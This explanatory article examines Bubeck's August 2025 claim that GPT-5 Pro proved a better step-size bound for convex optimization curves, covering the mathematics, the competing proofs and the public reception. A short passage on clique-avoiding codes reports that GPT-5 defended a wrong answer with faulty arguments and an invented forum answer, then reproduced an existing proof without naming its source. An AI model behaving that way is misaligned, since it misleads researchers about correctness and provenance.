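# Sébastien Bubeck's August 2025 claim that GPT-5 Pro proved a new result in convex optimization

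## The mathematical question and what GPT-5 Pro was asked

On 20 August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 Pro, a version of the company's language model that reasons at length before answering, had improved a bound in a recent paper on convex optimization. He offered this as evidence that the model can prove new mathematics. The proof was correct, but a later version of the paper, already public, contained a stronger bound that is the best possible.

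Convex optimization is the study of how to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bubeck was an expert in the field. The Computer History Museum's profile, *Sébastien Bubeck*, lists a book on the subject, a decade at Microsoft Research and a post as Microsoft's vice president for AI. Bass (2024) reported his move to OpenAI that October in *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI*.

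### Gradient descent and the limit on its steps

Let f be a function that gives a number f(x) for every point x, and suppose the task is to find the point where f is lowest. At each point f has a gradient, written ∇f(x). This is an arrow in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. If x is a single number, the gradient is simply the slope. Gradient descent starts somewhere and repeatedly moves against the gradient:

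xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ)

The number η (the Greek letter eta) is the step size, which is constant here. The method multiplies the slope of f by η to get the length of each step, so it moves far where f is steep and hardly at all where f is nearly flat.

The results in question assume two things about f. It is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. A convex function has no false valleys in which the method could settle. It is also L-smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change too abruptly:

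‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y

The double bars stand for length, and L is the smoothness constant. For a function of one variable, the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. Bubeck's textbook, *Convex Optimization* (2014), uses the same definition with β in place of L.

Gradient descent is certain to converge on a smooth convex function if and only if η is below 2/L, a fact that Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) call classical in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. The parabola f(x) = Lx²/2 shows why the method can fail at 2/L and above. Its slope at x is Lx, so one step takes x to (1 − ηL)x. With η = 1/L, the method reaches the minimum in one step. With η between 1/L and 2/L, it overshoots the minimum but gets closer with each step. At exactly 2/L, it alternates between x and −x forever, and above 2/L it moves further away with each step.

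One inequality explains most of this. L-smoothness guarantees that a single step from x lowers f by at least

η(1 − ηL/2) ‖∇f(x)‖²

The factor in front is positive exactly when η lies between 0 and 2/L. It is largest at η = 1/L, where the guaranteed drop is ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). *Convex Optimization* states the inequality in this form. This is why 1/L is the standard textbook step size, and the reason is unrelated to the question GPT-5 Pro received.

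### Convex functions and convex curves

Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) raised that question in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, and it concerns a different graph, the optimization curve. This curve plots the value of f after each step of gradient descent against the number of steps, with straight lines joining the points. People often watch it when they train a model. For η below 2/L the curve always goes down. The question is whether it is also convex, which here means that the decrease at each step, Dₙ = f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₊₁), is never larger than the one before.

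In practice, the shape of the curve matters for deciding when to stop. If the curve can flatten out and then drop sharply, someone who stops the computation at a plateau may do so just before the largest gain. A convex curve rules this out. If the last step lowered the value by 0.001, the next hundred steps together can lower it by at most 0.1. The value may still be far from the minimum, since a great many small steps can add up.

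Whether a convex (bowl-shaped) function produces a convex curve of values depends in general on the step size η. The plain parabola produces one for any η below 2/L, because each step multiplies x by the same factor, so the values and the decreases shrink in a fixed ratio. The bound at issue in August 2025 is the largest η for which a proof guarantees a convex curve for all convex functions.

Popular accounts often got this wrong. Tech2Geek described the result as a way for algorithms to "move faster while staying stable", and AllThings.How presented the bound as a limit on how large a "safe" step can be. But steps of 1.5/L were already safe, as were steps of 1.9/L, because both are below 2/L. The new bound doesn't make anything faster either. By the inequality above, one step of size 1.5/L guarantees a drop of 0.375‖∇f(x)‖²/L, which is less than the 0.5‖∇f(x)‖²/L guaranteed at 1/L. Someone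 already using steps of 1.5/L would run the same computation after the proof, and would have learned only that the function values cannot level off and then drop sharply.

### What the first version proved

Guy Barzilai of Tel Aviv University and Ohad Shamir of the Weizmann Institute of Science posted the first version of the paper in March 2025. Theorem 1 states that the optimization curve is convex for every convex L-smooth function and every starting point if η is at most 1/L. Theorem 2 states that for any η strictly between 1.75/L and 2/L, some convex L-smooth function and starting point give a curve that is not convex, even though the method still converges.

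The first version did not settle whether step sizes between 1/L and 1.75/L offer a guarantee. This gap could remain because the two theorems need very different kinds of argument. One counterexample is enough to show that a step size offers no guarantee, but proving that it does offer one requires an argument that covers every convex L-smooth function in any number of dimensions.

The badly behaved function is simple enough to work through by hand. Take L = 1 and let

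f(t) = t²/2 for t up to 1, and f(t) = t − 1/2 for t beyond 1

This is a parabola whose right arm becomes a straight line of slope 1. The slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so f is L-smooth with L = 1. We start at −1.8, where f is 1.62, and take two steps.

| Step size η | Points visited | Values of f | First decrease | Second decrease | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
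| 1.5 | −1.8, 0.9, −0.45 | 1.62, 0.405, 0.10125 | 1.215 | 0.30375 | convex |
| 1.75 | −1.8, 1.35, −0.4 | 1.62, 0.85, 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.77 | convex, but only just |
| 1.8 | −1.8, 1.44, −0.36 | 1.62, 0.94, 0.0648 | 0.68 | 0.8752 | not convex |

In the last row, the first step starts on the steep left side, crosses the minimum at 0 and lands well up the ramp, so most of the movement does not reduce the function value. The ramp is gentler than the parabola would have been at that distance, so the second step overshoots much less, ends close to the minimum and reduces the function value more than the first step did. After that, the points stay on the parabola, the third decrease is only about 0.023, and the method converges.

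A decrease of 0.68 followed by one of 0.8752 is unlikely to make anyone stop gradient descent too early. The effect is more serious when the step size η is closer to 2. With η = 1.99 and a start at −1.1, the same function decreases by 0.016 in the first step and by about 0.183 in the second, more than eleven times as much. This pattern of a plateau followed by a steep drop motivated the question.

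The number 1.75 is no accident of the starting point. Let the method start at −s for some positive s, with a first step that lands on the ramp. The first decrease is then

s²/2 − (η − 1)s + 1/2

and the second is

(η − 1)s − 1/2 − ((η − 1)s − η)²/2

The first minus the second is a quadratic expression in s, and for η from 1.75 up to 2 its smallest possible value is

η²(7 − 4η) / (2 + 2(η − 1)²)

Everything here is positive except possibly 7 − 4η, which is zero at η = 1.75 and negative above it. So for every step size between 1.75 and 2, some starting point breaks convexity. At η = 1.75 the worst start is s = 1.8, which is where the −1.8 in the example comes from. For other values of L, the threshold is 1.75/L. The calculation cannot show whether some other function already fails at a smaller step size, such as 1.6/L or 1.2/L, and that was the open part of the question.

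Barzilai and colleagues also showed that the length of the gradient never grows from one step to the next for any η below 2/L, even when the curve of values is not convex. In the counterexample with η = 1.8, the lengths are 1.8, 1 and 0.36. The researchers also showed that the curve is always convex for gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as the step size shrinks towards zero.

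### From the first version to the post

The second version of the paper, which added Moslem Zamani of UCLouvain as a third author, closed the gap by proving that the curve is convex for every η up to and including 1.75/L. This settles the question, because the counterexample above rules out a guarantee for any larger η. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the three-author paper in June 2025, about two months before Bubeck's post. Le (2025) restated 1.75/L as the exact threshold in a follow-up paper of 10 September, *Convexity of Optimization Curves*.

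Bubeck ran his experiment on 20 August, the day of the post. In a paper published that November with OpenAI colleagues and outside scientists, he wrote that he wanted to see whether GPT-5 could get from the first version of the convex optimization paper to the result of the second. That paper suited the test because it was too recent to be in the model's training data and because, as far as he and its authors knew, nobody had studied the question before.

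The experiment consisted of one exchange. Bubeck attached the PDF of the first version and asked, "Can you improve the condition on the step-size in Theorem 1?" He added that he wanted a better condition under the same assumptions. He didn't specify a target or suggest a method, but the paper contained a complete proof for step sizes up to 1/L, which the model could use as a starting point, and its Theorem 2 showed that no answer above 1.75/L could be right.

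After reasoning for 17 minutes and 35 seconds, GPT-5 Pro answered that the condition η ≤ 1/L could be relaxed to η ≤ 1.5/L, and gave a short proof using standard inequalities for smooth convex functions. It also noted that the new range stays below the region where Theorem 2 rules out a guarantee. The result covered two thirds of the gap left open by the paper's first version. It did not cover the range from 1.5/L to 1.75/L, which the second version had already settled.

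Bubeck checked the proof himself and found it correct. He also read the model's reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate work, to make sure it had not searched the web, where it could have found the second version.

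## What Bubeck, Ryu and the sceptics each claimed

### Bubeck's thread

Bubeck began his post with "Claim: gpt-5-pro can prove new interesting mathematics." He said he had given the model a convex optimization paper with a "clean open problem" in it, the model had proved a better bound than the paper's, and he had checked that the proof was correct.

Later in the thread, Bubeck wrote that the improvement would have deserved "a nice arxiv note", meaning a short paper on arXiv, the site where mathematicians post their work before a journal accepts it. He would not write one because humans "actually beat gpt-5 to the punch". He linked to the paper's second version, mentioned its additional author, and said that it closed the gap completely by showing that 1.75/L is the tight bound. Bubeck himself therefore disclosed that the problem was already solved and that the human result was better than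 the model's.

This disclosure weakens his claim less than it may seem to, because the claim was about what the model can do, and a published answer doesn't make a problem easier for someone who has never seen it. The order of events was also partly luck. If GPT-5 Pro had existed in the spring of 2025, and someone had given it the same request between the two versions of the paper, its proof would have been the best result known at the time.

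### Ryu's verdict

Ernest Ryu, a UCLA mathematician who specialises in optimization, replied with a thread on 21 August. He accepted the proof and was impressed that GPT-5 Pro had produced it after about 30 seconds of human input. He thought this could be very useful to the right user. But he judged that "an experienced PhD student could work out" the same proof in a few hours, because specialists already knew the main inequality it needed. He concluded that the model was "by no means exceeding the capabilities of human experts".

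Ryu judged the time the proof took separately from its difficulty. Half a minute of typing and less than 18 minutes of waiting had replaced some hours of a trained person's work, a real saving of time even if the work was routine. Ryu's assessment is consistent with Bubeck's claim, since Bubeck had not written that the model outdoes experts, but it contradicts much of what other people later wrote.

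By October, Ryu had used the model in his own research to prove a convergence result for Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a faster relative of gradient descent. In *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025), he and his co-author expected "inevitable misuse and accompanying noise" but expressed "firm optimism for the future of mathematics with AI". In an account of this work that OpenAI published in November, he called GPT-5 "a very unusual collaborator" because it would propose ideas "completely out of the blue". These comments were warmer than his August thread, though he had called the model useful there too.

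### The sceptics

Most of the sceptics were anonymous. A discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, contains a good sample of their objections. It was titled with Bubeck's opening words, *Claim: GPT-5-pro can prove new interesting mathematics*. Its roughly 160 comments include defences of Bubeck as well as attacks, and few commenters gave any credentials. The comments are worth reading for their questions, but they are not expert opinion.

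One commenter saw "a certain dishonesty in the tagline", arguing that Bubeck had announced an improvement on the state of the art and mentioned only in "a buried footnote" that the state of the art was already better. "Dishonesty" is too strong, because Bubeck disclosed this in the same thread, with a link. But the complaint about the order is fair. People on social media share the first post and seldom the replies, and Bubeck's first post described the problem as open when he knew it was closed.

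Other commenters pointed to his employer. One asked whether any mathematician had called the result new and interesting, or only someone at OpenAI. Some cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on GPT-4 with Bubeck as first author, as a sign that he tended to oversell. A commenter who claimed to be an assistant professor of theoretical computer science replied that Bubeck's peers respect him. His position hardly matters for judging the proof, which is short and public, so any specialist can check it. It matters more for what outsiders could not check in August, such as how many other problems he had tried and what the model had accessed while it worked.

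Several people worried about how many attempts the result had taken. One commenter wondered whether someone had run the model on a thousand papers and shown the one success, a question Bubeck did not answer until November. Another reported keeping a private collection of unpublished results from less active fields, on which every leading model had failed. A defender answered that the success rate need not be high, because a mathematician who can recognise a useful step saves time even if only one prompt in a hundred yields one. That is a good argument for using the model, but an outsider who has seen a single success still can't tell how often to expect another.

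A subtler objection was that people who already know the answer to a problem find it hard to keep that knowledge out of the question. Bubeck's prompt contained no target and no hint about method, so it did not obviously leak the answer. But he knew that the bound could be improved. A researcher reading the first version in March 2025 did not know whether any improvement on 1/L existed, and risked spending weeks on a fruitless search.

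The critics who wrote under their own names were not specialists in optimization. Gerard Sans, a software developer, called the achievement "dramatically oversold" in *Why OpenAI Claims of AI Mathematical “Proof” Miss the Point*. He holds that a language model continues patterns in text and understands nothing. He therefore thinks people should say that it "generated a candidate that happened to be correct", not that it proved a theorem, and should not infer general competence from one correct candidate.

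Apart from the warning about a single case, Sans's argument relies on Ryu's remark about the PhD student, which cannot support it. Ryu was estimating how hard the proof is, and a student who finds a proof in a few hours presumably understands it. Sans's view of language models would also apply equally if GPT-5 Pro had proved something far harder, so this episode is no evidence for it. Oddly, he wrote that the model had beaten the published bound and did not mention the second version, the most damaging fact available to him.

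In *Erdosgate*, Gary Marcus attacked a later announcement, Bubeck's October 2025 post that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many readers thought the model had solved the problems itself, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. The post came too late to explain the distrust in August, but both times readers inferred from a short post that the model had done more than it had.

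Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, whose theorem was at issue, were the best placed to judge the model's proof, but none of them appears to have commented on it publicly.

### How the claim grew

Others began retelling Bubeck's claim within hours. On 20 August an account called VraserX wrote that "GPT-5 just casually did new mathematics", in a post that AllThings.How later quoted. According to VraserX, Bubeck had given the model a problem "humans had only partially solved". The problem was only partially solved in the first version of the paper, but humans had solved it completely by August.

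On the same day, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman posted about early "signs of life" in new mathematics. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5 Pro Shows Breakthrough in Advanced Mathematics* turned this modest phrase into a business story about prospects for finance, engineering and education.

Ronnie Huss made the strongest claims in *The Last Human Bastion Fell*, where he called the result "Correct. Original. Historic." He didn't tell readers about the second version, which had a better theorem. He also suggested that AI may now settle in minutes what takes humans years, though Ryu had estimated that a human would need only a few hours for this proof.

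AllThings.How was more careful and reported the 1.75/L bound, but credited it to "subsequent human work". That work came after the first version of the paper but before GPT-5 Pro's proof, so a reader who takes "subsequent" to mean "after the model" will get the order wrong. The article did, however, report the critics' point that the stronger result was public earlier than the social media post implied.

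About two weeks later, Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025), three mathematicians at the University of Luxembourg, described the reception in *Mathematical research with GPT-5*. They wrote that many non-specialists saw "a historic moment", while researchers in the field reacted with more nuance, and they cited Ryu as the most notable example. The episode had led them to design an experiment of their own. Yet they too wrote that GPT-5 Pro had reportedly "solved an open problem". They added that Bubeck had supplied no details of his method beyond the claim and two screenshots. Neither their abstract nor their introduction mentions the second version, to which Bubeck had linked.

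This is better evidence for the complaint about the buried qualification than anything on Hacker News. Three attentive specialists in another branch of mathematics retold the story without the second version, so casual readers had little chance of noticing it. "Solved" is also stronger than what Bubeck reported, since the model had improved a bound but left part of the gap open. By October, *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025) had used plainer wording, crediting Bubeck with showing that the model "could improve a bound".

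### The November account

Bubeck's description changed too. In the November paper, the experiment opens a chapter called "Independent rediscovery of known results at the scientific frontier". The step-size bound is not in the separate chapter on new scientific results. Bubeck and colleagues counted four new results in mathematics, all from other problems.

Bubeck called his section "a warm-up for the rest of the paper" and its goal "more modest" than those of several later sections. He had only wanted the model to arrive at the second version's theorem, and he wrote that it fell short, with a result roughly half-way between the two versions. He also estimated the human effort, which he had not done in the opening post, writing that some experts could probably have found the improvement in hours and that most would have needed a few days.

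The mathematical facts are the same in both accounts, so the November paper was not a late admission of error. In August, Bubeck gave the second version as his reason for not writing up a discovery, but in November he described it as the result the model had tried to reach. He now presented the "clean open problem" as a known result.

He kept the core of his argument, however. He wrote that if the model could get from the first version to the second, this would indicate that it "could have counterfactually accelerated the scientific discovery process". That is, it could have saved the researchers time if they had had it in the spring. This part of the August claim is defensible even if the result wasn't new. OpenAI may also have found it easier to be modest about this result by then, because it had four others to present as new.

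### What "new" meant, and what else was in dispute

Much of the dispute is over the word "new". The model's theorem about gradient descent was not new, because the second version's guarantee for every step size up to 1.75/L already covered the model's, which went up to 1.5/L. The proof can still count as new if nobody had written down that argument before, and AllThings.How defended the claim on this ground. Mathematicians do publish new proofs of known theorems, but usually because the new proof is simpler or explains more. The result was also new to the model if the model had never been exposed to the second version. Bubeck's claim about the model's ability requires only this last sense, but few readers will understand "new mathematics" that way.

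The phrase "open problem" misled readers in a similar way, because it suggests a question that experts have tried and failed to answer. Diez and colleagues called the problem in their own experiment open "simply because it had not previously been investigated". The same was true of the step-size question, which Barzilai and colleagues settled themselves within months of raising it. Even on the day the first version appeared, improving on 1/L would have been progress on a new question that few people had tried to answer.

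The other disagreements are about facts. Ryu thought an experienced PhD student could find the proof in hours, while Bubeck thought most experts would need days. Bubeck was sure that the model had not copied the second version, but in August outsiders had only his word and the text of the proof as evidence. Comparing the proofs can help answer both questions, but it cannot show whether GPT-5 Pro would do as well on another problem. Bubeck's phrase "can prove" implied that it would, and the sceptics doubted this most.

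## The three proofs compared: how hard and how independent was the model's?

GPT-5 Pro's proof and the two human proofs are all based on the same inequality. When written in terms of that inequality, the proofs differ only in a few numbers, which determine the largest step size each can cover.

Three successive points of gradient descent are enough to work with. Call them x₀, x₁ and x₂, with gradients g₀, g₁ and g₂ and function values f₀, f₁ and f₂, so that x₁ = x₀ − ηg₀ and x₂ = x₁ − ηg₁. The second decrease is no larger than the first exactly when

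f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂ ≥ 0

A proof of this for any three successive points makes the whole optimization curve convex.

### Nesterov's inequality

For a convex L-smooth function and any ordered pair of points (i, j),

fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + ⟨gⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ⟩ + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²/(2L)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which for functions of one variable is ordinary multiplication. Without its last term, the inequality expresses only convexity, meaning that the graph never goes below its tangent at xⱼ. The squared term comes from smoothness. If the slopes at the two points differ by d, L-smoothness means the change takes a distance of at least d/L. At the other point, the graph is therefore above the tangent by at least the area of a triangle with base d/L and height d, which is d²/(2L).

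This inequality is Theorem 2.1.5 in Yurii Nesterov's textbook, and specialists have long known that no inequality of its kind can be stronger. In *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (2015), Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur proved that some convex L-smooth function fits a finite list of points, gradients and values if and only if Nesterov's inequality holds for every ordered pair of entries in the list.

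More familiar conditions are too weak for this. One of their examples has value 1 and slope −2 at −1, and value 0 and slope −1 at 0. Both tangents satisfy the convexity condition, and the slopes differ by no more than L = 1 allows, yet no smooth convex function fits. Nesterov's inequality rules the example out because it requires a value of at least 1.5 at −1.

Three points form six ordered pairs, so the six corresponding inequalities contain everything that convexity and smoothness imply about x₀, x₁ and x₂. Any valid proof about three successive points can use nothing else from those two assumptions.

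### GPT-5 Pro's proof, line by line

The model began with the pair (0, 1). Since x₀ − x₁ = ηg₀, Nesterov's inequality gives a lower bound on the first decrease:

f₀ − f₁ ≥ η⟨g₁, g₀⟩ + ‖g₁ − g₀‖²/(2L)

For the second decrease it needed an upper bound, and it took the pair (2, 1) without the squared term, which is plain convexity:

f₁ − f₂ ≤ η‖g₁‖²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

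f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂ ≥ η⟨g₁, g₀ − g₁⟩ + ‖g₁ − g₀‖²/(2L)

The inner product on the right can be negative, so the proof is not finished. The model replaced the g₁ in it by g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) and multiplied out:

f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂ ≥ −η⟨g₀, g₁ − g₀⟩ + (1/(2L) − η)‖g₁ − g₀‖²

One more standard fact disposes of the remaining inner product. Gradients of convex L-smooth functions are cocoercive, which here means that −η⟨g₀, g₁ − g₀⟩ is at least ‖g₁ − g₀‖²/L. Substituting this gives the last line:

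f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖g₁ − g₀‖²

The right-hand side is non-negative whenever η ≤ 1.5/L, which is the bound the model reported.

### One sum, three sets of weights

Cocoercivity is the sum of Nesterov's inequality for (0, 1) and the same inequality for (1, 0). GPT-5 Pro's proof is therefore a weighted sum of Nesterov's inequalities, using the pair (0, 1) twice, (1, 0) once and (2, 1) once. On the left the function values combine to f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂, and on the right a multiple of ‖g₁ − g₀‖² remains.

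The first version of the paper uses the same pairs with the same weights, though this is not obvious from its wording. It looks at the slope of f along the straight line from each point to the next. By convexity, f decreases most slowly at the end of the first step, so f₀ − f₁ is at least η⟨g₁, g₀⟩. It decreases fastest at the start of the second step, so f₁ − f₂ is at most η‖g₁‖². Cocoercivity then shows that the first decrease exceeds the second by at least (1/L − η)‖g₁ − g₀‖², which gives the bound 1/L. The only difference from GPT-5 Pro's proof is that the first version's estimate of the first decrease lacks the term ‖g₁ − g₀‖²/(2L), which accounts for the whole improvement from 1/L to 1.5/L.

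An appendix to the first version uses the path argument to show that f is convex along the whole path, including between the points. This stronger property fails as soon as η exceeds 1/L, even for the parabola f(x) = x²/2. From x = 1 with a step size of 1.5, the first leg overshoots the minimum and ends at −0.5 with f rising at a rate of 0.5, and the second leg starts with f falling at a rate of 0.25. The values at the points still form a convex curve, but following the path can't prove this. The one real idea in GPT-5 Pro's proof was to ignore the path and compare the values directly.

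The second version uses different pairs. It puts weight 3/2 on (0, 1), 1/2 on (2, 1) and 1/2 on (2, 0), and the function values again combine to f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂. The inner products collapse to −(η/2)‖g₁ − g₀‖². The squared terms contribute

(3‖g₁ − g₀‖² + ‖g₂ − g₁‖² + ‖g₂ − g₀‖²)/(4L)

The last two squares sum to at least ½‖g₁ − g₀‖² for any g₂, with equality when g₂ is midway between g₀ and g₁. The total is therefore at least ½(7/(4L) − η)‖g₁ − g₀‖², which is non-negative when η ≤ 1.75/L.

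| Proof | Weights on the pairs | Squared terms kept | Lower bound on f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂ | Largest step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2 on (0, 1), 1 on (1, 0), 1 on (2, 1) | one from (0, 1), one from (1, 0) | (1/L − η)‖g₁ − g₀‖² | 1/L |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2 on (0, 1), 1 on (1, 0), 1 on (2, 1) | two from (0, 1), one from (1, 0) | (3/(2L) − η)‖g₁ − g₀‖² | 1.5/L |
| Second version | 3/2 on (0, 1), 1/2 on (2, 1), 1/2 on (2, 0) | all | ½(7/(4L) − η)‖g₁ − g₀‖² | 1.75/L |

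Bubeck's description is consistent with the table. In the November paper, he called the model's argument "a more canonical variant of the v1 proof" and wrote that the second version needed "a clever weighting of different inequalities".

### Why the model's proof stops at 1.5

GPT-5 Pro discarded the squared term of the pair (2, 1), but keeping it would not have taken the proof further.

Suppose a proof uses only the model's three pairs. For the function values to come out as f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂, the weights on (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1) must be 1 + b, b and 1 for some b ≥ 0. With every squared term kept, the right-hand side is then

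η(b − 1)⟨g₀, g₁ − g₀⟩ + ((1 + 2b)/(2L) − η)‖g₁ − g₀‖² + ‖g₂ − g₁‖²/(2L)

The proof works only if this is non-negative for all vectors g₀, g₁ and g₂. If g₂ = g₁, the last term vanishes. If g₁ is also very close to g₀, the squared length ‖g₁ − g₀‖² is tiny compared with the inner product, which can have either sign. The expression can therefore be negative unless b = 1, which removes the inner product and gives the model's weights and a limit of 1.5/L.

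A concrete case shows what the three pairs miss. Let L = 1 and η = 1.6, and consider this list:

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| Slope | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Value | 0.5 | 0.18 | −0.396 |

The points follow the rule of gradient descent, and Nesterov's inequality holds for all three of the model's pairs. But the decrease grows from 0.32 in the first step to 0.576 in the second, so the curve is not convex. No smooth convex function could produce these numbers, because the slope would have to rise by 1.6 between x₂ and x₀, which are 0.64 apart, and L = 1 allows a rise of only 0.64. None of the model's pairs links the third point to the first, so a proof that uses only those pairs cannot rule the list out. Similar lists exist for every step size above 1.5. The pair (2, 0) excludes all of them for step sizes up to 1.75, which is why the second version needs it.

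Bubeck's remark that the model went about halfway between the two versions is fair as a description of the step size, but less so of the proof. In the borderline example from the first section, with L = 1, a step size of 1.75 and a start at −1.8, the slopes are −1.8, 1 and −0.4, and the third is exactly midway between the other two. The two decreases are equal, so a proof that reaches 1.75 has no slack and can use only inequalities that hold with equality in this example. The inequalities for all three pairs in the second version do so. The inequality for the pair (1, 0) has a slack of 0.98, so every weighted-sum proof of the optimal bound must give it weight zero. That inequality is one of the two halves of cocoercivity, and the model would have had to drop it to get from 1.5 to 1.75.

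### How hard was it?

Ryu argued in August that specialists already knew the key inequality and that the rest was a search in six dimensions. The six dimensions are presumably the weights on the six ordered pairs. Matching the function values fixes two of these weights in terms of the others, which leaves four to choose.

Researchers have methods for this kind of search. Taylor and colleagues, building on work by Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle, turned the search for worst-case guarantees into a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves reliably. The solution gives the weights for a proof. *On Fundamental Proof Structures in First-Order Optimization* describes the general recipe as a linear combination of all available constraints. In *Finding Simple Proofs for First-Order Optimization* (2026), Berg Thomsen, Upadhyaya and colleagues observe that many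 proofs in the field are a non-negative weighted sum of pairwise inequalities plus squares.

The solver's weights can be hard to interpret because many different combinations of inequalities may prove the same bound. Berg Thomsen and colleagues therefore search for combinations with as few inequalities as possible. Checking every subset takes too much computation for long runs of an algorithm, but six pairs have only 64 subsets. By their measure, the second version's proof is also no more complex than the model's, because each uses three pairs.

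This supports Ryu's assessment of the difficulty and even suggests that he gave the model too much credit. Someone who completed the six-dimensional search would find 1.75/L, not GPT-5 Pro's 1.5/L. A doctoral student trained in these methods could plausibly have beaten that bound in the few hours Ryu allowed for matching it.

Bubeck later estimated that some experts would need hours and most would need a few days. The two estimates are compatible if Ryu meant a student in his own subfield, where people routinely look for proofs as weighted sums, and Bubeck meant experts in convex optimization generally. Such an expert might start from the path argument in the first version and take a while to notice that it cannot be extended past 1/L. Barzilai and Shamir listed the range between 1/L and 1.75/L as an open direction when they posted the first version, so the improvement was not obvious to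 the two people who knew the question best, though it is not known how hard they had tried to find it.

Both men estimated the time after reading a finished proof, when the choice of inequalities already looks natural, and nobody appears to have tested their estimates by timing a group of optimization researchers working from the first version. Still, the algebra limits how wrong the estimates can be. The model kept the earlier proof's three pairs and all its weights, and recovered one term that the earlier proof had thrown away. That is competent work on a recent research paper, but it seems unlikely to take an expert weeks.

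### Could the model have copied it?

The second version was online when Bubeck ran his experiment, so copying was possible. The best evidence against it is in the mathematics, which anyone can check. Bubeck had asked the model to improve the condition, so if it had found the second version, it would have had good reason to answer 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro gave 1.5/L, a weaker bound, and its proof lacks the one pair that makes the human result work. A garbled memory of the second version would more likely have left some trace of that pair or of the fractional weights.

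The dates also make copying less likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 pro*, a reference page for developers, the model's knowledge ends on 30 September 2024, more than five months before the paper's first version appeared. That page describes a release from October 2025, after the experiment, but OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists the same cutoff for the standard model, released on 7 August, thirteen days before the experiment. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the training included no later text.

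OpenAI lists web search among the tools that GPT-5 supports, so the cutoff alone does not rule out that the model looked up the second version. The evidence that it did not is Bubeck's report that he read the reasoning trace and found no search. Outsiders cannot check this, because the published record of the exchange shows the prompt, the answer and the thinking time, but not the trace. Even without his report, though, the model's answer would be hard to explain if a search had turned up the second version.

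An older source may still exist. Bubeck believed that the question was new, but he was relying on what he and the paper's authors knew of the literature. The same November paper contains a case in which experts were wrong about whether a question was new, under the heading "Clique-avoiding codes: a cautionary tale".

Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had asked GPT-5 about a problem that had interested them for years and that they believed nobody had published on. In a network of n points, a clique is a group of points that are all connected to one another. The problem is to find how many parity checks (tests of whether a count is odd or even) a code needs to exclude every clique. A random construction needs about n. GPT-5's first responses defended this as essentially the best possible, with several faulty arguments and an invented answer from an online forum. When challenged, it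 produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that uses only that many, and believed they had settled the problem.

They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same bound nearly three years earlier, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that the model apparently reproduced Alon's argument without identifying its source. Alon's paper was old enough to be in the training data, though perhaps a model can arrive independently at the same short proof, as two people can. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro the question afresh, its answer named the paper.

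In the step-size case, the known human solution came after the model's stated cutoff, and the model's proof differs from it. An older, forgotten source is harder to rule out, as Guruswami and Gopalan's experience shows, but it would explain little, because the PDF that Bubeck attached already contained the first version's proof. That proof uses the same pairs and weights as GPT-5 Pro's and differs from it by one squared term.

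## Whether one success showed a general ability

A Hacker News commenter raised the problem of selection by imagining a model that was tried on a thousand papers and produced one lucky proof. Anyone who tries enough problems and reports only the successes can make a weak model look strong.

Bubeck replied in November. Bubeck and colleagues write that the step-size paper was his first attempt at an experiment of this kind, and that he tried no other paper. That answers the charge as the commenter put it, though outsiders have only his word for it. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed. A model that solves 5% of such problems has a 5% chance of passing a single test, so by the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt cannot rule out any success rate above 5%.

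Selection can also happen without anybody hiding a failure. Suppose twenty people each try one problem with a model that solves one in twenty. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them can truthfully report a success on the first attempt, and other people will share that report.

Another experiment in the November paper suggests that a single run can be a misleading guide to what the model can do. Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently worked them out himself. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, Lupsasca first posed the same problem in flat space, which the model solved in about ten minutes. He then repeated his original question word for word, and the model answered correctly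 after 18 minutes. Bubeck and colleagues concede that results can depend on fine details of the prompts and may be hard to reproduce.

### The internal models' 1.75/L

Bubeck ended his account of the step-size experiment with the stronger claim that OpenAI's internal models, which can work on a problem for a few hours, had derived the optimal bound of 1.75/L "from scratch". The models received only the question, without the first version of the paper, so they had no proof to adapt and no counterexample showing that the bound could not exceed 1.75/L.

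The only record of this is one sentence. Bubeck gave no prompt, transcript or proof, and he did not say how many attempts the models made or whether they could search the web. The answer had been public for months. GPT-5 Pro's bound was weaker than the published one, which is evidence that it was not copied, but a bound that matches the published one provides no such evidence.

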